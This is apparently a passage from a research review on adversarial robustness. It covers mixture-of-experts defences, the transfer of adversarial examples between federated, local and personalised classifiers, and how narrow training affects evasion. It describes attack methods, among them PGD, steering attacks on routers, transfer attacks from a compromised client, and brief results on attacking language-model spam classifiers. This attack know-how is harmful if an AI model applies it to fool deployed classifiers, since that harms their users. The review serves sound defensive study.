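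The dual model therefore still trades robustness for clean accuracy. Compared with RT-ER alone on CIFAR-10, it gained about 14 points of clean accuracy and lost about nine under the strongest attack reported for each. Joint training still helped considerably, since the separately trained version kept only 14.3% accuracy when AutoAttack targeted its standard half. A dual model also runs two mixtures on every image, which roughly doubles the computation.

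### One robust expert or all of them together

*Synergy-of-Experts* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an older method, needs only one expert to be right on each input, as long as the system picks that expert. Each expert is a network with a second output that estimates the probability it assigns to the true label. The system uses the answer from the expert with the highest estimate, so the estimates act as a router. With perfect estimates, the system would be right whenever any expert is right, which is at least as often as a majority vote.

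During training, each perturbed image goes mainly to the network that already handles it best. If ℓⱼ is the loss of network j on that image, the method minimises a smooth version of the smallest loss:

−σ ln Σⱼ exp(−ℓⱼ/σ)

If two networks have losses of 0.2 and 3.0 and σ is 1, about 94% of the training signal goes to the first, so the second can learn other images. Training first uses perturbations computed against each network in turn. It then uses perturbations computed against the whole system, because some perturbations fool every network without being the worst case for any of them. The first phase takes a lot of computation because, with three networks, it makes three perturbed versions of every image and runs all three networks on each version.

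On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 0.03, just under 8/255, the system kept 47.8% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 41.1% for the best of the four other multi-model defences. Cui and colleagues also tried attacks that targeted the confidence estimates together with the answer, which lowered accuracy to 45.6%. This is a useful adaptive test, and the system did fairly well on it. Against transferred perturbations, its lead over the next-best defence was only 0.4 points. The main comparison did not include a single-network baseline.

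In *Divided We Fall*, Meymani and Razavi-Far (2025) also retested this method and AdvMoE alongside their own design, which uses every expert for every input. They trained nine ResNet-18 networks separately, one on clean images, four on one-step perturbations and four on PGD perturbations of varying strength, then trained all nine together with a small router that gives each expert some weight. This soft routing avoids the jumps that mislead gradient attacks, and fooling one expert guarantees a wrong answer only if that expert has most of the weight.

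The table shows their CIFAR-10 results under 100-step PGD with three restarts, at 8/255.

| Model | No attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18, no adversarial training | 92.35% | 37.07% |
| One ResNet-18, trained on PGD perturbations | 87.99% | 58.05% |
| AdvMoE | 88.27% | 42.47% |
| Synergy-of-Experts | 81.69% | 62.03% |
| Divided We Fall | 91.19% | 64.2% |

The new design beat the single adversarially trained network by about six points under attack and three on clean images, but it took about 240 GPU-hours to train and runs nine networks on every image. A plain average of nine adversarially trained networks would have been a better baseline, because it would show whether the router and the specialisation improve results beyond what nine networks achieve without them.

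The first row suggests that the attack was weak. Networks without adversarial training usually have almost no accuracy left at this budget, and the undefended mixture in the AdvMoE paper had 0% accuracy under 50-step PGD. Here an undefended ResNet-18 kept 37%, and seven other undefended networks kept 38% to 46%. Meymani and Razavi-Far ran an attack they call adaptive, but it averages gradients over random runs of a model that is deterministic at inference, so it amounts to ordinary PGD. It had no separate objective for the router, and they did not use AutoAttack.

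The retests are hard to rely on for the same reason. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, AdvMoE's accuracy was 42.7% after 50 steps of PGD and 8.3% after 100 steps of an attack labelled adaptive. Extra steps rarely make that much difference, so at least one figure is probably misleading.

### Specialists for different perturbation norms

The case for experts that differ is strongest in Robust CurveMoE, published by Zhang and Wang in August 2026. A single network has to compromise between the norms, while a mixture could in principle keep a specialist for each and send every input to the right one.

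Training each specialist from scratch would be expensive, so Zhang and Wang take them all from one curve. They train one network against ℓ1 perturbations and another with the same layout against ℓ∞ perturbations. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two networks' parameters, every t between 0 and 1 gives another network with parameters

(1 − t)² θ₁ + 2t(1 − t) ω + t² θ₂

Only ω, which bends the curve, needs further training, and its objective covers all three norms. Networks near each end of the curve are best against the norm used to train that end, while those in between do better against ℓ2. Updating only the most influential 30% of the curve's parameters cut this stage's training time by 36% with little loss of accuracy.

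Zhang and Wang then pick four networks from the curve, the best on clean images and the best against each norm. They copy each network's three most important layers for robustness, so that each of these layers has four experts and a top-1 router. All the other layers are shared. Finally, they train the experts and routers together on clean and perturbed images.

Before the specialists are picked, the strict rule excludes any network whose lowest accuracy across the norms is more than two points below the best candidate's lowest accuracy. Suppose one candidate keeps 28%, 35% and 19% accuracy under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, and another keeps 40%, 33% and 11%. The second is the better ℓ1 specialist, but the rule excludes it because its lowest accuracy is eight points worse. If it were included, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget could steer images to it and exploit its 11% accuracy.

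Their main measure is union accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly under attacks in all three norms. They used AutoAttack to compare the mixture with two single networks, one trained on the strongest of the three perturbations for each image (MSD) and one taken from a similar curve (ERMC). On CIFAR-100, the mixture's union accuracy was 18.23%, 2.37 points above ERMC, the better of the two. On ImageNet-100, it was 39.65%, 2.13 points above ERMC. The mixture also had higher clean accuracy than either single network on both datasets.

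Loosening the rule makes the mixture much less accurate against the attack that steers images to the ℓ1 specialist. On CIFAR-100, widening the margin from two points to five cut accuracy from 14.6% to 10.0%, which was nearly all of the loss. On ImageNet-100, the same change cut accuracy from 38.2% to 31.8%, but most of the loss came from widening the margin further, to ten points.

The same test also weakens the headline result. The steering attack stays within the ℓ∞ budget, so any image on which it succeeds can't count towards union accuracy. On CIFAR-100 the mixture's true union accuracy is therefore at most 14.58%, below ERMC's measured 15.86%. On ImageNet-100 it is at most 38.18%, a lead of at most 0.7 points. A single network has no router to steer, though a better attack might lower its score too. So even with the exclusion rule, it isn't clear that the mixture beats a single network.

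Union accuracy under AutoAttack rose to 19.45% on CIFAR-100 and 42.93% on ImageNet-100 with five expert layers, then fell slightly with seven. Training on CIFAR-100 took 14.6 hours with three expert layers and 35.5 hours with seven.

### How different can the experts be?

Most of these methods gain robustness partly by limiting how much the experts differ. Robust CurveMoE does this most explicitly, with experts that come from the same curve, share most of their layers and must pass the exclusion rule. RT-ER and the second step of Wang and colleagues' method train experts on inputs that would normally go to other experts, which makes them less specialised. Divided We Fall first trains each expert differently, then trains all nine on the same mixed batches.

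*Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) directly limits the difference between experts in models that match images with text. One expert learns to keep matching a perturbed image with the right text, and the other learns to keep its internal representation of the image stable. Additional losses make each expert learn from the other's objective. The paper shows that these losses pull the experts' parameters together when the experts differ only slightly.

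The bound of Puigcerver and colleagues includes a router term that grows as the experts sharing the weight disagree more. But a mixture of identical experts would be no better than one of them alone.

Robust CurveMoE gives an idea of how much the restriction reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the strict rule lowered clean accuracy by 4.4 points compared with the loosest one, and accuracy against ℓ1 attacks by 3.3 points. On ImageNet-100, these accuracies fell by only 0.3 and 1.7 points, while accuracy under the steering attack rose by 22.5 points.

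AdvMoE's results are consistent with the same trade-off. Its lead over the other training methods grew as each expert used more of the layer's channels. When each expert uses 80% of the channels, any two experts share at least three-quarters of theirs. Larger experts also have more capacity, so overlap may not be the cause. With ten experts, the routers became harder to make robust, and the mixture's accuracy under attack fell.

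But experts don't have to be alike everywhere. A specialist in vehicles can be bad at recognising cats if no perturbation within the budget can make the router send it one. A stable router therefore lets experts specialise more. RT-ER doesn't take advantage of this, because its penalty applies to the second-ranked expert whether or not an attacker could reach it. Wang and colleagues come closer to doing so, since they attack the router to find which experts to strengthen.

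They also produced the most stable router of these methods. Under their router attack, its measured sensitivity was 0.823, compared with 261.8 after ordinary adversarial training. But a router can also become stable by no longer dividing the work, since one that sent every clip to the same expert would have a sensitivity of zero.

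## Do adversarial examples transfer between global and local models?

Many attackers have only one model from a split system and must rely on transfer attacks to fool the others. They compute a perturbation on the model they have, called the source, and use it against the model they want to fool, called the target. For example, someone might download a public global model and use it to attack a private version that a company has tuned on its own data. Splitting protects users from one another if perturbations rarely transfer, but if they usually do, a single leaked model puts all the others at risk.

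### Why perturbations carry over

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a simple estimate of how much damage a transferred perturbation does. For a small perturbation, the target's loss rises by about the perturbation multiplied by the gradient of that loss. With an ℓ2 budget of ε, the best perturbation for the source is a step of length ε along the source's own gradient. The target's loss then rises by about

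ΔL ≈ ε · ‖∇L‖ · cos θ

where ‖∇L‖ is the length of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. A white-box attacker would follow the target's own gradient, which makes cos θ equal to 1, so ε · ‖∇L‖ is an upper bound. The cosine is the share of the white-box effect that a transfer attack keeps.

Suppose the target's gradient has length 2 and the budget is 0.5. A white-box attack raises the loss by 1. If the cosine between the two models' gradients is 0.3, a transfer attack raises the loss by 0.3 and would need about 3.3 times the budget to match the white-box attack. A cosine of 0.3 is still far above chance, since two random directions among the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.02.

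The estimate contains two of the three factors that Demontis and colleagues identify: the size of the target's gradient and the alignment of the two gradients. The third is how much the source's loss would change if the source were retrained on a different sample of the same kind of data. When the loss changes a lot, the attack can reach a peak in the loss that exists only in that source. They tested these factors on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, and found that perturbations from simpler sources usually transferred better.

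Splitting can affect all three factors, some of which depend on which model is the source. The angle between two gradients doesn't, but a local model trained on few examples may be a less stable source than a global model trained on all the data. Perturbations could therefore transfer more easily from global to local than the reverse. The estimate assumes small perturbations or nearly linear models, so it's only a rough guide.

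Directions other than the gradient can also fool a model. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) looked for many directions at right angles to one another that each raise the loss enough to do so. If each direction needs a cosine of at least α with the gradient, there can be at most 1/α² of them, because the squares of their cosines can't add up to more than one. For α = 0.2, that allows up to 25 directions.

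On MNIST, with an ℓ2 budget of 5, an average of 44 adversarial directions per image fooled one fully connected network, and about 25 of these also fooled a second. Random perturbations drawn from the space these directions span fooled the first network in 99% of cases and the second in 89%. Two convolutional networks shared only about 2 of 15 directions, but random perturbations from the space still fooled the second network in 63% of cases.

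Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between two models' decision boundaries, where each model's answer changes. They moved each image in a straight line until it had crossed both boundaries. The gap between the two crossing points was usually smaller than the distance from the image to either boundary. This held for logistic regression, support vector machines and neural networks, and also in directions unrelated to an attack. A perturbation that goes somewhat past the source model's boundary is therefore likely to cross the target model's too.

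Adversarial training didn't move the boundaries far enough to stop transfer. In one test, the average distance to the source model's boundary was 1.64, and adversarially training the target widened the gap between the two models' boundaries from 0.32 to 0.63. The distance and the widened gap add up to 2.27, less than half the perturbation budget of 5. However, on a specially built version of MNIST, perturbations did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model, although both were easy to fool directly.

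The models in each of these pairs had learned the same task from similar data. Local models often have less in common.

### Forty clients with unlike data

Someone with a copy of a jointly trained spam filter could use it to write messages that get past other users' filters. In *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2023) tested such attacks among 40 clients (data holders) with different mixes of data. They compared three training methods. In the first, all clients trained one shared model. In the second, each client trained a local model only on its own data. In the third, FedEM, the clients jointly trained three component models, and each client combined their outputs with its own fixed weights. FedEM resembles a mixture of experts, except that its weights depend on the client instead of the input.

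Every client used its own model and data to attack every other client, with ten-step PGD and an ℓ2 budget of 4.5. Kim and colleagues also simulated an outsider who trained a separate shared model and used it to attack the clients. They ran the tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (with 50 clients), CelebA (celebrity photographs in 16 classes) and news articles labelled real or fake. The table shows average accuracy.

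| Dataset | Models | No attack | Attack from another client | Attack from outsider's shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Shared | 93% | 0% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Local | 38% | 33% | 38% |
| CIFAR-10 | Personalised | 76% | 13% | 21% |
| CelebA | Shared | 78% | 0% | 13% |
| CelebA | Local | 61% | 37% | 34% |
| CelebA | Personalised | 81% | 13% | 26% |
| News | Shared | 61% | 0% | 25% |
| News | Local | 79% | 23% | 48% |
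| News | Personalised | 76% | 26% | 48% |
| CIFAR-100 | Shared | 31% | 1% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Local | 29% | 4% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Personalised | 34% | 3% | 2% |

A client attacking the shared model has the victim's exact parameters, so the shared models' results against other clients (0% or 1%) come from white-box attacks. All the other attack results involve transfer.

On CIFAR-10, perturbations seem to have transferred poorly to and between local models. Local models had 38% accuracy on clean images and 33% under attack, but Kim and colleagues measured the first on the victim's data and the second on the attacker's. A local model would probably make more mistakes on another client's images even without a perturbation, so the attack may have done less damage than the difference suggests. To isolate the attack's effect, we would need the victim's accuracy on the attacker's clean images,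 which they don't report.

The same problem affects the news results. Accuracy of 23% on a two-class task is worse than guessing, which suggests that attacks transferred well, but a client that had seen mostly real news might also do badly on another client's fake news without any attack. The results are also averages over clients that differed widely, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points for the local news models.

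CIFAR-100 is the clearest counterexample. The local models had nearly the same clean accuracy as the shared model, but were only 4% accurate under attack from other clients and 2% under attack from the outsider. Kim and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy and robustness on this dataset too, but separate training gave almost no protection.

To explain the CIFAR-10 results, they measured the gaps between clients' decision boundaries, as Tramèr and colleagues had done. In adversarial directions, the average gap was 24.0 for local models and 4.5 for personalised ones. With a budget of 4.5, a perturbation that barely fools one local model will often stop well short of another's boundary. In directions towards real images of another class, the gap was 24.2 for local models and 6.8 for personalised ones. The personalised models' gradients were also better aligned with each other than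 the local models' gradients were.

These results favour local models only against attackers who lack their parameters. The local models had no adversarial training, and an attacker who obtained one could run PGD on it directly, which Kim and colleagues did not test. The 33% is also of little use to someone choosing a classifier, because the model is right on only 38% of clean images.

### Adversarial training for personalised models

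Kim and colleagues' defence, pFedDef, adds adversarial training to FedEM. Each client perturbs part of its data using its current model, and the clients then train the three components on both clean and perturbed examples. Some clients may lack the computing power for this, so those with power to spare can make extra perturbed examples to compensate. The shared and local models in the next table also had adversarial training.

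| Dataset | Models | No attack | Attack from another client | Attack from outsider's shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Shared | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10 | Local | 30% | 28% | 28% |
| CIFAR-10 | pFedDef | 66% | 48% | 62% |
| CelebA | Shared | 78% | 18% | 69% |
| CelebA | Local | 58% | 35% | 37% |
| CelebA | pFedDef | 78% | 35% | 61% |
| News | Shared | 61% | 0% | 61% |
| News | Local | 79% | 48% | 40% |
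| News | pFedDef | 79% | 52% | 53% |
| CIFAR-100 | Shared | 37% | 7% | 31% |
| CIFAR-100 | Local | 26% | 7% | 9% |
| CIFAR-100 | pFedDef | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The paper's headline claim of a 60% relative gain refers to the rise from 30% to 48% on CIFAR-10. This is a real benefit if clients can see only their own models. But the 30% comes from a white-box attack and the 48% from a transfer attack, so the comparison doesn't show that a personalised model is harder to fool when the attacker has it. Against the outsider, who had to rely on transfer in both cases, the shared model did better on all four datasets.

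Personalised models may also be less separate than they look. All clients receive the same three components, so an attacker lacks only the victim's data and three weights. The attacker could look for a perturbation that makes all three components give the same wrong answer, which would fool the victim whatever its weights. Kim and colleagues tried something similar by averaging perturbations from up to three clients with different kinds of data. This weakened FedEM but had little effect on pFedDef. Attacking the components jointly would be a harder test, because averaging separately computed perturbations can cancel out useful changes.

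After adversarial training, the gap between personalised models' boundaries in adversarial directions rose from 4.5 to 32.7. Kim and colleagues conclude that the training pushed the models apart. I suspect much of the increase arose simply because adversarial training moves boundaries farther from the data. When the distances to two models' boundaries both grow, the difference between them tends to grow too. The models' gradients became only slightly less aligned, and the gap in directions towards real images rose only from 6.8 to 8.8.

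A simpler way to personalise is for each client to tune the adversarially trained shared model on its own data. This raised robustness to attacks from other clients to a level similar to pFedDef's, though too much tuning reduced clean accuracy.

### From a few clients' data to the shared model

Li, Gao and Wang (2024), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, tested the opposite direction, from local to global. Their attacker controls a few clients that behave normally during training but never sees the shared model's parameters, which some phone apps hide from the user. The attacker trains a source model on those clients' data and uses it to attack the shared model.

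CIFAR-10 was divided at random among 100 clients, with 500 images each, so the clients had similar data. The attack was ten-step PGD at 8/255. Among images that both models classify correctly before the attack, the transfer rate is the share of perturbations fooling the source model that also fool the target. This keeps errors on clean images separate from errors caused by the attack.

With one client's data, the transfer rate to a ResNet-50 was only about 3%. Starting from a network trained on ImageNet and varying the training images raised the rate to 36% with one client's data and 48% with two clients' data. The rate reached about 80% with seven clients' data, and using AutoAttack instead of PGD pushed it past 80% with only three. So a single local model can be a poor source of adversarial examples because it has learned too little, and an attacker can partly fix that without obtaining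 any more of the clients' data.

A source trained on 20 clients' data reached a transfer rate of about 90%, but one trained on the whole dataset reached only 72%. Li and colleagues suggest that once the source is accurate enough, the main influence on transfer is that the source was trained centrally while the target was trained by averaging many clients' updates. When they trained the source by averaging too, its transfer rate kept rising with more clients and reached 99%.

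In separate tests, transfer rates fell as the clients' data became less alike, as the number of clients grew, and as the server averaged more clients' updates in each round. Most of these tests used a source model trained on all the data, so they don't show how well one unusual client could attack the shared model.

The study also illustrates why low transfer isn't the same as robustness. About 28% of the eligible perturbations from the centrally trained source model failed to fool the shared ResNet-50, but the same kind of shared model kept 0.05% accuracy when attacked directly with PGD.

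### Averaging models trained on separate data

Local models can also be combined into one classifier. *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks* (Andreina, Zimmer and Karame, 2024) divided CIFAR-10 among three, five or seven models, chose training settings for each one separately, and averaged their outputs. It compared this with ordinary ensembles whose members were each trained on all the data. The attacks were designed to transfer and used several source models at once, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

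They report a robust accuracy of 73% with seven models that also differed in design and training method, compared with 37% for an ordinary ensemble of seven. Clean accuracy was 82% for the divided system and 94% for the ordinary ensemble. However, they count an attack as successful only if it changes the system's answer, so an image the system already got wrong counts as robust if the answer stays the same. In one test, "robust accuracy" was even slightly higher than clean accuracy. At worst, the 73% includes all of the 18% of clean images that the divided system got wrong, which would leave 55% correct under attack, still well above the ordinary ensemble's 37%.

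It's less clear that dividing the data caused the gain. In the paper's statistical analysis, about 35 points are attributed to separate tuning, but the separately tuned models were also trained on separate data, while the ordinary ensembles had neither separate tuning nor separate data. Testing an ensemble of separately tuned models that were each trained on all the data would help distinguish the two effects. Neither making the models' data less alike nor using different network designs had a significant effect. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, ordinary ensembles already scored about 94% on the same measure, and separate tuning made no significant difference.

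Andreina et al. and Li et al. disagree on whether dissimilar data reduce transfer. Both may be right about their own systems, because averaging updates produces one shared model, while averaging outputs keeps the models separate. The data in Andreina et al.'s test were also only moderately dissimilar.

### Models that share only some classes

Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, found that a perturbation made on one specialist does not necessarily fail on another that has learned mostly different classes. They trained pairs of models, each model on half of a dataset's classes, and varied how many classes and training images the two shared. They measured an attack's success by the drop in the target model's accuracy on the shared classes, so every pair had some classes in common.

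| Dataset | Correlation of success with shared classes | Correlation of success with shared images |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.82 |

On CIFAR-100, attacks were more successful on average when the models shared fewer classes. Richards and colleagues had no explanation for this. Results on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet also varied more between runs when fewer classes overlapped, which makes attacks harder for both attackers and defenders to predict.

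An attacker can reduce that uncertainty. Richards and colleagues changed PGD so that each step averaged 100 perturbations, each computed with a random set of the source model's classes hidden. The attack then relied less on any one class. On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, its success hardly depended on how many classes the models shared, but still rose with the number of images they shared.

The tests let each pixel value change by up to 0.3, nearly ten times the usual 8/255, and such large changes can fool models that have little in common. The tests are therefore weak evidence about small perturbations, but they undermine the assumption that different classes are enough to stop transfer. The three detectors that He and colleagues attacked also had different jobs, and transfer between them ranged from 18% to 96%.

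### A different copy for every user

A company can also make models differ on purpose. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) considers a seller whose customers can query their own copies of a model but can't see the parameters. For example, a malicious customer might test altered road signs on their own car, then place one where another customer's car will pass.

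Training each copy from a different random start reduces transfer but takes a lot of computation. The paper proposes changes to a single trained model that take less. One adds a hidden component to each copy, whose steeper gradient leads attackers in a misleading direction. In an attack on traffic-sign classifiers that used only the copies' answers, 6.5% of perturbations transferred between separately trained copies and 0.5% between copies with the hidden component. The changes lowered clean accuracy by around two percentage points on CIFAR-10 and less than one on traffic signs. Attacks succeeded more often when customers pooled their copies, though the success rate rose gradually with the number of copies.

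These rates are probably low partly because of the attack. It looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer, so it stops just past the decision boundary. Demontis and colleagues point out that perturbations that cause confident mistakes transfer better.

A second method in the paper has a more basic weakness. It gives each customer a copy of the model that shuffles the original probabilities among the classes in a different order, multiplies them by a constant such as 0.8, and adds the result to the original probabilities. Suppose a perturbation makes the original model give "dog" a probability close to 1 for a picture of a cat. Every copy then gives "dog" a score of about 1 and some other class about 0.8, so they all classify the picture as a dog. The method can stop perturbations that only just fool one copy from fooling the others, but not those that make the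 original model confidently wrong.

### Which directions have researchers tested?

| Study | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | One client's model | Another client's model |
| Kim and colleagues | Outsider's shared model | One client's model |
| Li and colleagues | Model trained on a few clients' data | Shared model |
| Andreina and colleagues | Several separately trained models | Average of local models |
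| Richards and colleagues | Model of half the classes | Another model of half the classes |
| Zhang and colleagues | One customer's copy | Another customer's copy |

Only Kim and colleagues test transfer from the global model to individual local models, and only Li and colleagues test transfer from local to global. None of these studies tests both directions on the same models. Comparing the two papers doesn't settle which direction is easier, because they differ in how similar the clients' data are, in the budget and in how they measure success. A direct comparison would test both directions on the same models and count only images that both models classify correctly before the attack.

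### How strong are current transfer attacks?

Most of the federated tests used plain PGD, which is a weak transfer attack. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared more than a hundred attacks under common settings. The main comparison used perturbations computed on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255. A basic iterative attack much like PGD fooled the ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images but fooled seven other undefended networks on only about 20% on average. The best attack, OPS, fooled those seven on about 96%. It averages over many randomly altered versions of the image and the ResNet-50, which keeps the perturbation from depending on one model's peculiarities.

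The seven targets had learned the same classes as the source, so these rates don't apply directly to local models. But they suggest that low transfer under PGD may be due more to the attack than to the models. It would be useful to rerun Kim and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test with a newer attack, since the local models' boundaries were far enough apart that the models might still resist it.

Wang and colleagues also found flaws in earlier comparisons. Some newer attacks did no better than older ones that their inventors had left out of the tests. Other papers compared attacks of different types that an attacker could have combined, or tested perturbed images without first saving them as ordinary image files, which rounds the pixel values. The benchmark is also flawed, because it counts every wrong answer as a success, even on images the target would have got wrong anyway. An adversarially trained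 target was wrong on about 40% of images even under the weakest attacks, and it would probably have got many of those wrong without any perturbation.

Large perturbation budgets can make transfer look easier than it is. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) recommends a main test with a budget of 4/255, on images that all the compared systems classify correctly without an attack. It also recommends testing whether attacks can produce a chosen wrong answer, since heavy distortion alone is less likely to do that. At 4/255, most attacks almost never produced the chosen answer.

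The choice of source can have the opposite effect. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) compared attackers limited to undefended sources with attackers who could also choose defended ones. With the wider choice, the expected loss of accuracy nearly quadrupled on CIFAR-10, rising by 12.6 points, and about doubled on ImageNet, rising by 4.2 points. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) likewise found that perturbations computed on adversarially trained models transferred better, especially to other adversarially trained models. This may be why adversarial training lowered the target's accuracy under attack by up to 5.9 points when Richards and colleagues applied it to both source and target on Mini-ImageNet.

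When Kim and colleagues tested adversarially trained models, the outsider apparently used an undefended source model, so the 77% for the shared model and 62% for pFedDef on CIFAR-10 may be too high. Clients attacking one another used adversarially trained source models, so the 48% for pFedDef comes from a harder test, though it still used ten-step PGD.

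## Does narrower training make a component easier to evade?

A specialist has an easier task than a global model, so it may be able to use a simpler function whose output changes less when the input changes slightly. But it usually learns from fewer examples, and training a robust classifier takes many. Which effect is larger seems to depend on whether the split narrows the task, the training data or both.

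### Simpler models and fewer labels

Demontis and colleagues found that simpler models are harder to evade, in tests on handwritten 8s and 9s and on Android malware. For each learning algorithm, they trained two models on the same data, one with strong regularisation and one with weak. Regularisation penalises large parameters, which limits how steeply the output changes with the input. When the attacker had full access, the strongly regularised model was harder to fool for every algorithm. The comparison works only within one algorithm, though. On the digits, a logistic regression model had the steepest gradients but wasn't the easiest to fool.

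The two models in each pair had the same task and examples, so this result doesn't show that a narrower task makes a model simpler. An engineer who trains a large network on a small specialist dataset can easily get a steeper function than the task requires. Network size doesn't reliably predict how easy a model is to evade either. In *From Attack to Defense* (2024), two attacks on CIFAR images needed larger perturbations against lightweight networks than against heavier ones, while a third was least effective against medium-sized networks.

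*Robustness from Simple Classifiers* comes closest to a controlled test of specialisation. It compares adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks that used the same CIFAR-10 images but differed in how many classes were merged into a single "other" class. The narrowest network only had to separate one class, such as dogs, from everything else, while the broadest had to name all ten. To make the comparison fair, the test counted only perturbations that moved an image into or out of the chosen class.

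Robust accuracy fell as the number of labels rose, across 20 random orderings of the classes. Cutting the labels from ten to six made little difference, but cutting them to four or two raised robust accuracy considerably. With ordinary training and no attack, extra labels slightly improved accuracy.

Combining ten such networks, one per class, into a full classifier removed most of the benefit. Under 20-step PGD at 8/255, the combination was 44.4% accurate and a single ten-class ResNet-18 was 43.2% accurate, although the combination had about ten times as many parameters. An attacker can often beat the combination by fooling just one of its ten networks. The paper's attacks were adapted to the combination but didn't include AutoAttack, so even this small gain is uncertain.

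Each of the ten networks learned from the whole dataset. The paper also reports that one-versus-one classifiers lost a lot of clean accuracy and that a two-level hierarchy had poor robustness. Both designs normally train some networks on only part of the data, which may be one reason they did worse.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, varied the number of MNIST classes from two to ten. They kept the network the same except for its last layer and always used 10,000 training images. Networks with fewer classes were more robust, but they also had more training images per class, with 5,000 for two classes and 1,000 for ten. In a second version, the researchers used every available image of each class, which gave the broader networks more data in total. Robustness still fell as the number of classes rose. Both versions used a weak one-step attack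 and tested each network only on classes it had learned, whereas an expert in a working system may also receive images of other classes.

*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports the same trend for networks with ordinary training on three datasets, and suggests combining models that each handle a simpler task. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) gives some theoretical support by deriving an upper limit on robustness that falls as the number of equally likely classes grows. But an upper limit can't show that a classifier with few classes will be robust.

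### What less data costs

Schmidt and colleagues showed in 2018 that robust classification can need far more data than ordinary classification. In their example, a single training example is enough to build an accurate classifier, but the number needed to build a robust classifier grows roughly with the square root of the number of values in each input.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) uses a constructed task to prove that the gap can be much larger. Each input has several large features, each either +1 or −1, and one tiny feature whose sign gives the label. A classifier that uses the tiny feature gets every clean input right, but an attacker can erase that feature with a tiny change. A robust classifier has to work out the label from the large features, and the rule connecting them to the label is arbitrary. With 16 large features, there are 65,536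 possible combinations, so 1,000 training examples cover at most about 1.5% of them, and the classifier can only guess the labels of the rest.

This task has only two labels, so having few labels doesn't guarantee that robust learning will be easy. Dividing the inputs among experts wouldn't help either. If each of 16 experts handled a sixteenth of the combinations, it would also get about a sixteenth of the examples, so its examples would still cover at most about 1.5% of its combinations.

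Real images share some of this structure. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most, which left about 2% of the variation. An ordinary network trained on what remained still classified about 85% of test images correctly. A small perturbation can overwrite the faint patterns this network used, so a robust classifier can't depend on them.

Prach and Lampert also trained robust networks on parts of CIFAR-10, training longer on the smaller parts to keep the total computation equal. Each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy by about five percentage points at a small ℓ2 budget of 36/255. If the trend held, a hospital with a tenth of the pooled data would lose around 17 points by training only on its own data. That estimate assumes the hospital's model has the same task as the global one. A class specialist has an advantage over the hospital's model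 because it can learn from every available example of its classes.

### Data and capacity together

Mądry and colleagues found that robust networks need extra capacity, but at current data sizes capacity may not be the main limit. Prach and Lampert trained networks that could fit the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly, even with perturbations about seven times their usual size limit, but the networks did much worse on new images. Prach and Lampert expect larger models to help once there is far more data. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that model size mattered more when training included synthetic images, which supports this.

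Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put both factors into one formula. They adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the loss, which combines errors with and without an attack, as

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The other letters are positive constants for images of a given quality. The first term shrinks as the network grows, the second shrinks as the data grow, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. More parameters can't reduce the second term, so a specialist with too little data stays weak however large it is.

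Both expectations can be right under the formula. Splitting a classifier usually raises each component's loss by lowering N and D, but the narrower task may reduce that loss by lowering A, B or E. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their constants only for the full ten-class task, so their results don't show how much a narrower task would help.

They do show that robust training can use a lot of data. Their best network trained on 300 million synthetic images and kept 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, three points above the previous record. The most efficient way to use extra computation was to increase model size and data at roughly the same rate if the synthetic images were good, but to put a larger share into model size if they were poor. By this reasoning, a specialist with a small but well-chosen dataset may lose less robustness than the size of the dataset suggests.

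Larger text classifiers are not reliably more robust. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked language models adapted to tasks such as detecting spam. On film reviews, one attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and a model with 12 billion parameters less than 20% of the time. On spam, the same attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with about 124 million. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer perturbed examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation. A small specialist may therefore end up less robust, because it has fewer examples and learns less from each one.

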